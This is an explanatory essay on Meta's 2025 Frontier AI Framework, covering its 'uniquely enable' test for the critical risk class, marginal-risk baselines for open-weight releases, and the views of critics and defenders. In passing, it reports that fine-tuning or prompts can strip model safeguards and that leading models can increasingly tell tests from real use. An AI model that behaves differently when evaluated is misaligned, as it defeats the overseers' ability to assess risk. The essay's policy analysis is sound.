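# Whether requiring that a model "uniquely enable" catastrophe makes open-weight release thresholds unreachable

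## What Meta's rule said

In February 2025, Meta, which develops the Llama AI models, wrote a "uniquely enable" test into its policy on catastrophic risk, the Frontier AI Framework. Under this test, Meta would place a model in the most severe of three risk classes only if a scenario that could lead to catastrophe would not happen without that model. Critics objected that no model could ever meet this condition, because an attacker needs many things besides a model and can usually find a similar model elsewhere. Defenders answered that a developer should count only the risk its own release adds. The dispute matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back once it has published them.

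### Open weights

A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone who has the file can run the model. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-5 to itself and let customers send requests to the model, while Meta put the weights of Llama 4 online for download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights the public can download. It distinguishes this from "open source" because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Llama's licence also restricts what users may do with it, so Llama is usually not considered open source, although Meta describes its approach that way.

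Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model from their pages, which stops many casual users but doesn't remove the copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts itself, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back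 once they are out.

The developer also loses its other means of control. A company that hosts its model can screen requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Anyone running a downloaded copy can switch off the filters or fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) until it stops refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this onerous. If the developer later fixes a flaw, it can't require people running downloaded copies to install the fix.

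Open-weight release also has real benefits. Researchers who could never afford to train a leading model can study one, a hospital can keep patient data on its own machines, and programmers can adapt a model to a language its developer ignored. Bengio and colleagues write that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. A developer who accepts this still has to decide in advance when a model would be too dangerous to publish.

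### The promise made in Seoul

A risk threshold is a level of assessed risk at which a developer has said it will act, for example by withholding a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body to which Meta belongs, dates the first policies with such thresholds to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. Under these policies, if a model shows an ability that could enable extreme harm, the developer must add safeguards, and if the safeguards fall short, it must hold the model back or stop work on it. The Forum favors writing such rules early because the harms might be irreversible and might arrive with little warning.

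In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Meta, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risk below the threshold.

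The signatories could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. They had to explain publicly how they had chosen their thresholds, with specific examples of intolerable situations. The commitments also set a practical condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR.

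### From catastrophe back to capability

Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, shortly before the French summit. The announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), presented the framework as fulfilling the Seoul promise and outlining how the company weighs risk in release decisions. It also said that open sourcing AI is "not optional; it is essential" to American leadership.

Version 1.1 of Meta's framework (Meta, 2025) starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes and works backwards. It defines these as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harms that could plausibly follow directly from access to an advanced model. Other developers had tied their thresholds to particular capabilities. Meta objected that the same capability can serve good and bad ends, and that capabilities change quickly while the disasters worth preventing stay much the same.

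The list has six entries. Three concern computer security:

- a fully automated break-in at a company that follows best security practice;
- automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them;
- widespread economic damage from long-running scams carried out at scale.

The other three concern chemical and biological weapons:

- the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill;
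- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled groups;
- the development of biological weapons with novel capabilities.

Meta stressed that these entries came from its threat modelling and did not describe anything its current models could do.

An outcome had to meet all four of Meta's criteria to get onto the list. It had to be plausible, meaning that Meta could trace a causal path to it and simulate at least part of that path. It had to be catastrophic. It had to be "net new", which Meta explained as something nobody can currently bring about "with existing tools and resources". And it had to be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that either the damage is felt immediately or no feasible measure would stop it from following.

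Under a parenthetical qualification to the net-new criterion, an outcome counts as new if it is not yet possible at the stated scale, or for the stated kind of actor, or at the stated cost. Criminals already run long scams, but Meta listed damage from scams that software carries out from first contact to moving the money, for significantly less than the same services cost on the black market. A weapon that a government laboratory can already make could likewise qualify when the actor is a small group of amateurs.

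Meta derived one or more threat scenarios from each outcome, eight in all. Each scenario describes how a particular kind of actor might use a model to bring about that outcome. For the spread of known weapons to less skilled people, one scenario is that small cells acquire enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work, and another is that they reliably carry out difficult laboratory protocols.

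Meta defined a scenario as an essential part of the path to the outcome, not everything an attacker would have to do, and much of the evaluation depends on that definition. Meta reasoned that if a model cannot uniquely enable the essential part, that part remains a barrier and nobody can use the model to bring about the catastrophe. Even if the model can uniquely enable that part, the catastrophe does not necessarily follow, because there may be other barriers further along the path.

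Meta then identified each scenario's enabling capabilities, which are the abilities a model must have before anyone could use it to carry out the scenario. The published examples are broad. The automated break-in requires a model that can reliably solve complex hacking challenges at a professional level. The small-cell scenario requires graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, and the ability to summarise technical material for people without training. Meta kept the detailed steps of its scenarios private, saying it was still working out how to balance transparency against security.

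### Evaluation

Before and during training, Meta compares a new model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', to see whether its abilities are developing as expected. Meta also runs an "absence validation test" on an early version of the model to check whether the enabling capabilities are present and how strong they are. If they are too weak, training continues and Meta keeps monitoring the model. If they are strong enough, Meta assesses whether the model could uniquely enable the scenario. It typically repeats the evaluations as training nears its end.

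The testers are supposed to examine the model as an attacker would have it, with the software tools available at the time. They may also consider the cost of the attack and whether the attacker could get computing power, restricted materials or laboratory space. The assessment also depends on whether Meta plans closed deployment inside its own products, limited release to trusted partners, or full release, which is how it publishes weights.

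One of the instruments is the uplift study, which measures uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. One group works with the model, a control group works without it, and the researchers compare results. The result therefore depends on what the control group may use. Meta's definition limits that group to "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Bengio and colleagues define such studies more loosely, allowing any relevant baseline, and give internet access without AI as an example.

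A model's measured effect can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose that out of 100 novices attempting a laboratory task, 10 succeed with the internet alone, 30 succeed when they can also use last year's models, and 35 succeed with the new model. The new model adds 25 successes compared with the internet alone, but only five compared with everything people already have, which is the baseline Meta's definition would use.

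The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to set a baseline for a whole risk policy. A developer can fix the acceptable level of risk at a certain date and hold every later model to it. Or it can assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it can put a careful developer at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. With marginal risk, the baseline moves as existing tools change, which can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which danger rises gradually. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, had chosen the marginal approach in its 2024 report on open model weights, counting closed models among the existing technologies.

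Meta set no numerical thresholds. It wrote that the science of evaluation was too immature to provide definitive metrics for uplift, or a fixed set of scores showing that a model was good enough at the enabling capabilities. Instead, experts, sometimes including outsiders, discuss the evidence, and senior managers approve the final assessment of uplift.

### The three classes

At the end of this process Meta assigns the model to a class.

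| Class | Test | Consequence | Access and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario that might suffice for a catastrophic outcome, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts; protection against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
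| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to execute one | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team; protection against hacking and theft |
| Moderate | The model would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release, with mitigations that depend on the test results and the release plan | Depends on the release plan |

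Meta defined "uniquely enabling" in an appendix as meaning that the model is "an essential controlling factor" in what happens. Meta placed a model in the critical class if it determined that a specified threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The test therefore concerned the individual model, not what AI in general makes possible. "Uniquely enable" remained Meta's main standard until 7 April 2026, when its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the phrase with "substantially contribute to".

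Meta was not entirely consistent in using the word "uniquely". It appears in the critical row of the company's table, in the introduction and in the appendix, but in the section on how evaluation works, Meta writes only of establishing whether a model "would enable execution of the threat scenario". The high row also omits the word and excludes any model that enables a scenario, so a model that enables one, but not uniquely, fits neither row as written.

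After a critical finding, Meta first pauses development. While it tries to reduce the risk to moderate, it runs a new round of threat modelling to check whether anything else would still prevent an attacker from causing the catastrophe. Suppose a model is the only available tool that lets a small untrained group carry out a dangerous laboratory protocol. Meta might conclude that the group would still be unable to obtain the materials. It would then add that obstacle to the framework as a further threat scenario and reassess the model, which could drop to the high class under the updated framework. Development would stay paused only if no barrier remained, and then until Meta had found adequate mitigations.

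Under the mitigation clause, whether a model falls in the critical class depends on how Meta plans to deploy it as well as on the model itself. Meta's examples of mitigations include fine-tuning, filters against misuse, blocking access from certain countries, and releasing a model in stages. A filter on Meta's servers can protect a model that people reach only through Meta's products, but it offers no protection once people have the weights.

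Release, though, depended on the line between the moderate and high classes. Meta stated that it would not release a model externally if evaluations put it in the high class. A model reaches that class by giving significant uplift, even if the scenario would be possible without the model. The uniqueness test determined only whether Meta would stop developing a model it was already bound to keep in-house.

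For models below the critical class, Meta also reserved the right to weigh benefits against risks when deciding how to develop and release them. A leadership team reviewed the residual risk (what remained after mitigation) and made the final decision. The team could ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the release.

### Which models the framework covered

The framework applied only to "frontier AI", which Meta defined in two ways. The introduction covers Meta's forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, the same wording as in the Seoul commitments, which Meta cites in that sentence. The appendix defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, under development for release or deployment, that "exceed" those capabilities. The introduction's definition would therefore have covered a new Llama model that only matched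 the best model in the world, but the appendix's would not. Neither would have covered a model that trailed the best.

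## The case that the threshold can never be crossed

Criticism of the wording began within days. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, asked in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* on 6 February 2025 what Meta meant "uniquely" to exclude. In particular, it asked whether a new model would still count if another model could enable the same scenario, or if a small group of human experts could design the biological weapon themselves. The Center found no clear answer in Meta's text.

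Under Meta's appendix, a model was critical only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, a model fails that condition if a rival's model is equally capable. It is harder to say whether a model also fails it because a few experts could build the weapon themselves. Meta wrote its scenarios for particular kinds of attacker, and a small untrained cell might not be able to recruit those experts.

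The Center also objected to the requirement that a model show "all" the enabling capabilities for a scenario before Meta tests whether it could uniquely enable that scenario. In the small-cell case, a model with the scientific knowledge but no ability to explain it to untrained people would not meet this requirement, although an attacker might still find it very useful. The Center concluded that a model that helps with only one important step would escape some of Meta's safeguards, and that Meta had given itself reasons to apply them to fewer models.

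*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) makes a related complaint. The paper, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Meta promised to look for new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios if it found that a model could carry out an existing scenario from end to end. The paper calls this "a high bar that may miss harmful capabilities at lower levels". This criticism concerns the search for new risks, not the critical class itself, but it reflects the same worry that a model able to carry out a whole scenario will already have been able to do many dangerous things for some time.

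### A baseline that moves

To judge whether a scenario would occur without a particular model, Meta has to take the rest of the world as given, including other developers' models. Stelling and colleagues object that this defines risk relative to existing capabilities rather than by absolute harm. Several other developers also measure themselves against competitors, so when one lowers its standards, the baseline drops for the others too.

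In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found such comparisons in at least six of thirteen published frameworks. They worry that using competitors as the baseline lets the least responsible developer set the standard for everyone, though they do not object to marginal risk in general. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

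Meta's version goes further than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In their 2025 policies, those two companies treated a rival's weak safeguards as possible grounds for an exception but left their thresholds unchanged. OpenAI also committed to confirming the facts rigorously, announcing any change and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meta made the comparison with rivals part of the threshold itself. If a rival's model would serve the attacker just as well, Meta's model has not reached the critical class, so Meta has no exception to announce.

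*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two baselines a developer might compare a model with. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one limited to 2023 technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers don't consistently specify which they use. With the post-AI baseline, every model can look safe on its own while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

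The uplift example shows how this could happen. The new model there raised the number of successful novices from 30 to 35 out of 100. If each of the next five models also adds five, 60 novices will succeed, although no single release added more than five. Nobody can undo these increases if the models' weights are open.

The Real AI newsletter's post *marginal risk is bs* makes a blunter argument against the concept in general, without discussing Meta. It argues that a developer can always shrink its marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that the increases from several developers add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent.

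A reader who replied to the post worked through a more extreme case. Suppose that three developers are each 80 per cent likely to build a superintelligent system that could kill everyone, that each has only a 10 per cent chance of making its system safe, and that the first system built decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is about 89 per cent. With only two developers it is still about 86 per cent, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The case concerns AI that escapes control, which Meta's framework didn't cover, but the same arithmetic can make each party look nearly harmless when measured separately, for any harm that several parties could each cause.

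### The opposite complaint

Some early readers of the framework worried instead that Meta's "net new" criterion would make the critical class too easy to reach and leave nothing in the high class. An outcome counts as net new if it isn't yet possible at the stated cost. People can already make some biological weapons, as the anthrax attacks in the United States showed. But if a model makes such an attack cheaper, it "uniquely enables" the attack at the new price. On this reading, any model that gives real help towards an attack people can already carry out goes into the critical class.

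This and the Center's worry can't both be right, because one reading leaves the critical class empty and the other puts far too much into it. Which result follows depends on how narrowly Meta describes the scenario. A model can easily be uniquely enabling if the scenario specifies a price, a deadline and a type of attacker. This is almost impossible if the scenario is described only as "somebody makes a known weapon", since somebody already can.

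### The argument in steps

The complaint that the critical class is out of reach can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. A model reaches the critical class only if it enables a threat scenario that would not occur without that particular model.
2. A model that supplies only part of what an attacker needs does not enable the scenario.
3. Every model supplies only part of what an attacker needs, because an attacker also needs things like materials, equipment, money and practical skill.
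4. Whatever help one model gives, an attacker can get from another model or from human experts.
5. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, the scenario would occur without that model.

Conclusion: no model reaches the critical class.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 are enough to establish the conclusion, and so are premises 1, 4 and 5. A defender of Meta's rule who wants to show that the conclusion is false therefore has to rebut both arguments.

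Premise 1 comes from Meta. Premises 2 and 3 extend the Center's objection to the word "all", and premises 4 and 5 give the strictest answers to its two questions about "uniquely". The Center itself made the much weaker prediction that fewer models would face safeguards, not that none would.

Meta's definition of a scenario as one essential part of an attack gives a reason to doubt premises 2 and 3. Premises 4 and 5 depend on what rivals have released and on what attackers would do with it. Someone who thinks only added risk should count could also accept all five premises but deny that the conclusion is a fault.

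### From stopping development to releasing weights

So far the argument covers only the critical class, but release depended on the line between moderate and high. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of an index that compares AI companies on safety, summarises the high class as models that give significant uplift but cannot yet "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The summary includes no assessment of the word "uniquely", but it fills a gap in Meta's table, where a model that enabled a scenario, though not uniquely, fitted neither row. If the Institute has read Meta correctly, such a model belongs in the high class if it gives significant uplift, and Meta keeps it in-house.

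So a model can fail the uniqueness test and still be barred from release. To argue that the release threshold is also unreachable, critics need a further argument, which they can base on Meta's definition of uplift. That definition lets the control group use existing AI models. If comparable models are already available, the new model will show little uplift over them, and Meta can class it as moderate, the category it releases. This is premise 4 again, and it would apply even if Meta had not used the word "uniquely".

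For open-weight models, then, the baseline matters more than the word "uniquely". Deleting that word from the critical row would change when Meta stopped development, but it would not affect release decisions, because Meta would still compare each new model with everything already online.

### Three meanings of "unreachable"

Critics can mean three different things when they say that the threshold can't be crossed, and each needs different evidence.

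The boldest claim is that no possible model could cross the threshold. This is a claim about the meaning of the rule, so a single conceivable exception would refute it. For example, a model might let amateurs carry out a dangerous laboratory protocol at a time when no other model can do this and no expert will help them. That model belongs in the critical class unless premises 2 and 3 exclude it.

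A weaker claim is that no model could cross the threshold while several developers have similarly capable models. Whether this is true depends on how far rivals are behind the leader, whether attackers can get hold of their models, and how long a lead lasts. The answer could differ between hacking and biology, and it could change from year to year. Most of what Williams and colleagues and the paper on baselines say about competitors supports this kind of claim, and their arguments don't require the stronger claim that the threshold can never be crossed.

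The third claim is that Meta has enough discretion to argue that a model has not crossed the threshold, even when it has. This claim has the best support in the text of the framework. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 50 per cent for describing its thresholds in words, which matched the highest score among the other companies, and 0 per cent for quantifying them. They gave it 10 per cent for specifying how good its safeguards must be, because Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate".

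Under the mitigation clause, Meta could also avoid a critical finding by planning a narrower deployment, or by citing safeguards so restrictive that the model would be much less useful. This would do little for a company set on publishing weights, since downloaders can remove the safeguards. But the clause does make it easier for Meta to continue development without breaking its promise to stop.

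To decide whether its model is unique, Meta must also judge other companies' models, about which it may know little. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta would apply its definition. They warn that developers who rely on public claims about a competitor's model may overestimate what it can do, and that commercial pressure may encourage this mistake. Under Meta's rule, overestimating a rival's model makes Meta's own look less unique. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, but it applied the stronger protections anyway. Meta's definition of "uniquely enabling" does not require the company to take similar precautions when it is uncertain.

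Outsiders would find it hard to catch an error. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta zero for internal audit and 10 per cent for external audit, but they looked only at published documents, so Meta's private practice may be better.

### What the critics liked

The same reviewers praised much of the framework. The Center for AI Policy commended Meta for keeping the promise it made in Seoul, and found it refreshing that a company that campaigns for open-source AI conceded that some models may be too dangerous to release. Other early readers said the commitment not to deploy dangerous models was stronger than they had expected.

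Stelling and colleagues rated Meta's threat modelling the best of the twelve and gave the company the highest mark, 75 per cent, for describing the outcomes it wanted to prevent. By their account, only Meta had both a clear commitment to halt development at a critical threshold and a clear process for deciding when to do so, which they called "highly commendable". Meta scored 50 per cent for the halt itself, and no company scored higher. In the same passage, Stelling and colleagues noted that the commitment applied only to models that "uniquely enable" a scenario.

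They suggested that Meta publish the evaluations and cut-offs it was actually using, even if these were cautious estimates that it would later revise. This has become more pressing since February 2025, when the Center complained that nothing in the United States obliged Meta to follow its own framework. California's SB 53 now provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its published framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A regulator would have trouble showing that Meta had violated its framework, because Meta itself interprets the framework's central term.

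## The case for counting only the risk a release adds

Meta judges a model against whatever else an attacker could use. Critics object to this, but defenders reply that any sensible assessment has to do it. A developer deciding whether to publish a model is choosing between releasing it and not releasing it, so harm that would happen either way gives it no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Meta's reasons

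Meta said it based its framework on outcomes partly because a list of outcomes would last longer than a list of capabilities. It also expected the list to help it focus on hacking and on chemical and biological weapons rather than on theoretical dangers that its models might never pose.

Meta also wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model just because it has a particular ability. An attacker whose model has doctoral-level knowledge of virology may still fail because they have no laboratory.

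Finally, Meta did not want to hold back useful models that pose no catastrophic risk. It called the benefits of advanced AI the reason to develop it, but conceded that it could not measure them well. A model may speed up research, for example, but the value of that research is hard to estimate, and the model's contribution is hard to separate from other influences. Meta counted outside scrutiny among the benefits of publishing weights, because independent experts can then test the model and improve the methods for assessing risk.

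These reasons support some parts of Meta's rule better than others. Durability is a reason to start from outcomes, but a developer can do that and ask only whether its model makes an outcome more likely. The "net new" criterion works against durability, since an outcome stops qualifying once existing tools can bring it about. A developer that doesn't want to hold back harmless models needs to compare a release with what would happen anyway, but it needn't require that the model be the only one that could help. Meta kept the outcomes-led approach in 2026 when it dropped "uniquely enable" as its main standard.

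### Outcome-based thresholds

Four days after Meta published its framework, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared this approach with three others:

- A compute threshold is a limit on the computing power that goes into training. It is easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computing power.
- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators set such limits for catastrophic failures per flight hour, but they have a long record of accidents to draw on, and AI developers don't.
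- A capability threshold names an ability that would be unacceptable without safeguards. Most developers use this type. It is easier to test than a risk estimate, but it can miss how people will actually use the model.
- An outcome-based threshold, the type Meta uses, starts from intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that lead to them.

The Forum gave much the same reasons as Meta for outcome-based thresholds, including durability. It thought these thresholds might also link capability thresholds, which developers can test, to risk thresholds, which are closer to what people care about.

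Technical measures can quickly become outdated. NTIA's *Recommendations*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open model weights, gives an example. A 2023 executive order had defined models of concern partly as having at least tens of billions of parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet that definition, but it beat Llama 2 70B, which was large enough, on several benchmarks.

The Forum's support for outcome-based thresholds is weak evidence that they work. Meta is a member, its framework was the only example the Forum cited, and the Forum left open how a developer should determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

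### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for the comparison that Meta's rule requires. Its 25 authors came from universities, advocacy groups and companies, including Meta. The method has six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, and measures the marginal risk of open models against older technologies, closed models or another relevant reference point. One of the paper's two worked examples is the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent.

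1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case, individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a Telegram bot built on older techniques had generated more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.
3. Establish what defences already exist. The software ran on ordinary devices and had spread too widely to suppress, but social media companies could remove the images, and a non-profit coordinated removals across platforms.
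4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. People could fine-tune an open model to produce images of a specific person and share the result with others who had no technical skill. They could also get round its safeguards easily, and victims had already suffered harm in several documented incidents.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many of the models ran on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was not feasible. Authorities and platforms could still act against versions built for abuse and against the images themselves.
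6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Safeguards on future models would not stop people from misusing the ones already in circulation, and stricter moderation might drive the abuse to smaller or encrypted platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here, even though Photoshop already existed. They reached the opposite conclusion about tools that search software for security flaws. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this. Both ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, could spot a flaw in the code the researchers tried. A company hosting a closed model would also struggle to tell an attacker looking for flaws from an engineer doing the same.

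The second conclusion is out of date. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become far better at finding and exploiting flaws, so anyone using the method today has to repeat it from the second step.

The fourth step allows several baselines. An analyst can compare an open release with the existing situation or with a hypothetical one, such as releasing the same model only through the developer's servers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers now widely use marginal risk but measure it against different baselines.

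Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. In one, Gopal and colleagues warned that untrained people could use models to obtain pandemic viruses. They described the threat clearly but did not compare the model's help with information already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that such a gap did not make a study wrong, but it meant the study alone could not show that open models had increased the risk.

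They did not offer the method as a complete rule for release. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks or count what is lost by withholding a model, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out scenarios in which AI itself takes control.

### The US government's version

Five months later, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) applied the same idea to public policy. The executive order had asked for advice on whether the government should restrict open weights, and 332 people and organisations sent comments. In its comment, Meta called for a "marginal risk analysis" of the risks "uniquely presented by open foundation models", and compared these risks with those of older technologies and closed models.

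NTIA's *Background* chapter set three conditions for counting a risk or a benefit as marginal:

- It had to be greater for powerful models with open weights than for powerful models without them.
- It had to be greater than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for less powerful AI models.
- It had to come from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

NTIA adopted this approach so that the government would not restrict open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it added that the existence of unsafe systems did not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model". An official could use NTIA's comparison to decide whether to single out open models for restriction and still conclude that a developer should withhold a dangerous one.

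On the evidence available in mid-2024, NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, offered more help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It added that information might not be an attacker's main obstacle. It called the marginal risk from hacking unclear, since attackers with few resources had been getting better tools for years and models might only continue that trend. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, or promising never to restrict them.

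NTIA's finding about weapons was soon in doubt, as Anthropic's uncertainty over Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 showed. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the danger can grow after release. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get round a model's safeguards, and more fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. Neither case shows that a model has enabled a catastrophe, but developers can no longer rely on NTIA's finding when assessing a new model.

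### When withholding a model achieves nothing

Marginal analysis supports an argument for release. Suppose anyone can already download a model that would help an attacker as much as a new one. If the developer withholds the new model, the attacker uses the old one, so nobody is safer and honest users lose the new model's benefits.

Williams and colleagues describe similar reasoning in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 policies. Anthropic argues that if a rival has crossed a threshold without equivalent protections, relaxing Anthropic's own protections would add only a small risk. OpenAI argues that such a rival limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. Williams and colleagues find the basic idea intuitively reasonable and compare it to biology, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add relatively little risk if several already do. However, those laboratories operate under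 strict oversight that AI companies don't face.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter applies the argument to countries. If other countries capable of building powerful models let developers publish the weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. American restrictions could also slow safety research and drive investment and talent abroad.

The argument holds only if the attacker already has a substitute that is as cheap and as usable as the new model for the kind of attacker in the scenario. A matching benchmark score isn't enough. If the existing model needs a rack of expensive chips and the new one runs on a laptop, many more people can use the new one. The same is true if the existing model takes an expert to set up and the new one works immediately.

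The substitute also has to be as free of safeguards as the model being released. A closed model often isn't, because its developer controls access to it. NTIA notes that companies can also add safety examples when customers fine-tune a closed model, and that such measures don't reliably work once the weights are public. But Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people sometimes get around their safeguards with prompts or remove them by fine-tuning. A developer that treats a closed model as a substitute therefore needs evidence of how well that model's safeguards withstand these attempts.

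A release may add risk even when a good substitute is already available. Williams and colleagues point out that total risk may rise with the number of people using risky models. It can also rise if two models with different strengths are more dangerous together than either is alone. A new model could match a rival's on every test and still give attackers a useful second tool.

If an existing model would serve an attacker just as well as the new one, it would probably serve most honest users well too. Withholding the new model would then prevent little harm but also sacrifice little benefit. NTIA accounts for this by counting marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. A defender of release can still point to the benefits of a second supplier, such as more competition or a model that works better in a neglected language. Those benefits have to come from differences between the models, and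 the developer must check that the same differences don't help attackers.

The risk a release adds also depends on when it happens. If only closed models have a dangerous ability, publishing weights with that ability lets people run it without supervision for the first time. NTIA calls the interval before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". In 2024, commenters gave NTIA estimates of its length from about six months to a year and a half, though several said no general estimate was possible. Withholding a model during this interval may prevent harm even if someone else will eventually publish an equivalent.

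### Who has to prove it

If a study finds no added risk, there may be none, or the study may have been too weak to detect it. The release decision then depends on the burden of proof. A developer that requires proof of danger will release the weights, while one that requires proof of safety will wait.

NTIA put the burden of proof on those who want the government to intervene. It wrote that restrictions on publishing weights "should require significant evidence of risk" and that the government should consider intervening once marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits. Kapoor and colleagues likewise advised policymakers to consider further measures after research had reduced the uncertainty and shown significant marginal risk.

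*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI policy, reverses the burden of proof by making the degree of openness depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with other available models can help measure marginal risk. But it rejects basing open-weight releases on comparisons with earlier ones, calling this "a slippery slope".

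Many cases still depend on what a rule assumes when evidence of added risk is missing. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing tools. Testing had also become harder, because leading models could increasingly tell a test from real use. Under a rule that requires proof of added risk, a developer could release a model because nobody had made the right comparison.

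NTIA recognised a version of this problem. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model's weights might appear only after its release.

A defender of marginal analysis can partly answer this by proposing to gather evidence before publishing. NTIA recommended studying closed models as an early indication of what open ones would soon be able to do. A developer can also release in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest, and found no evidence of misuse during that time. One commenter, Anthony Barrett, urged NTIA to go further, proposing that developers first offer restricted access and publish the weights only once they were confident enough that they could manage the risks.

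Who is deciding also matters. NTIA was considering laws that would bind every developer, could conflict with constitutional protections for speech, and might prevent the research needed to settle the question. A company deciding about its own model, by contrast, can test the model privately and release it later if the results are reassuring, but it cannot reverse a release. Thin evidence can therefore justify a company's decision to wait even when it would not justify a government ban.

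Tse and colleagues propose keeping the marginal approach but requiring the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open releases that exceed the best closed models. In their view, a release that merely reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. Developers would therefore have the most to prove when their models are most likely to add something new. Under Meta's framework, by contrast, a model stays out of the critical class if there is unresolved doubt about whether it belongs there.

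### Added risk without uniqueness

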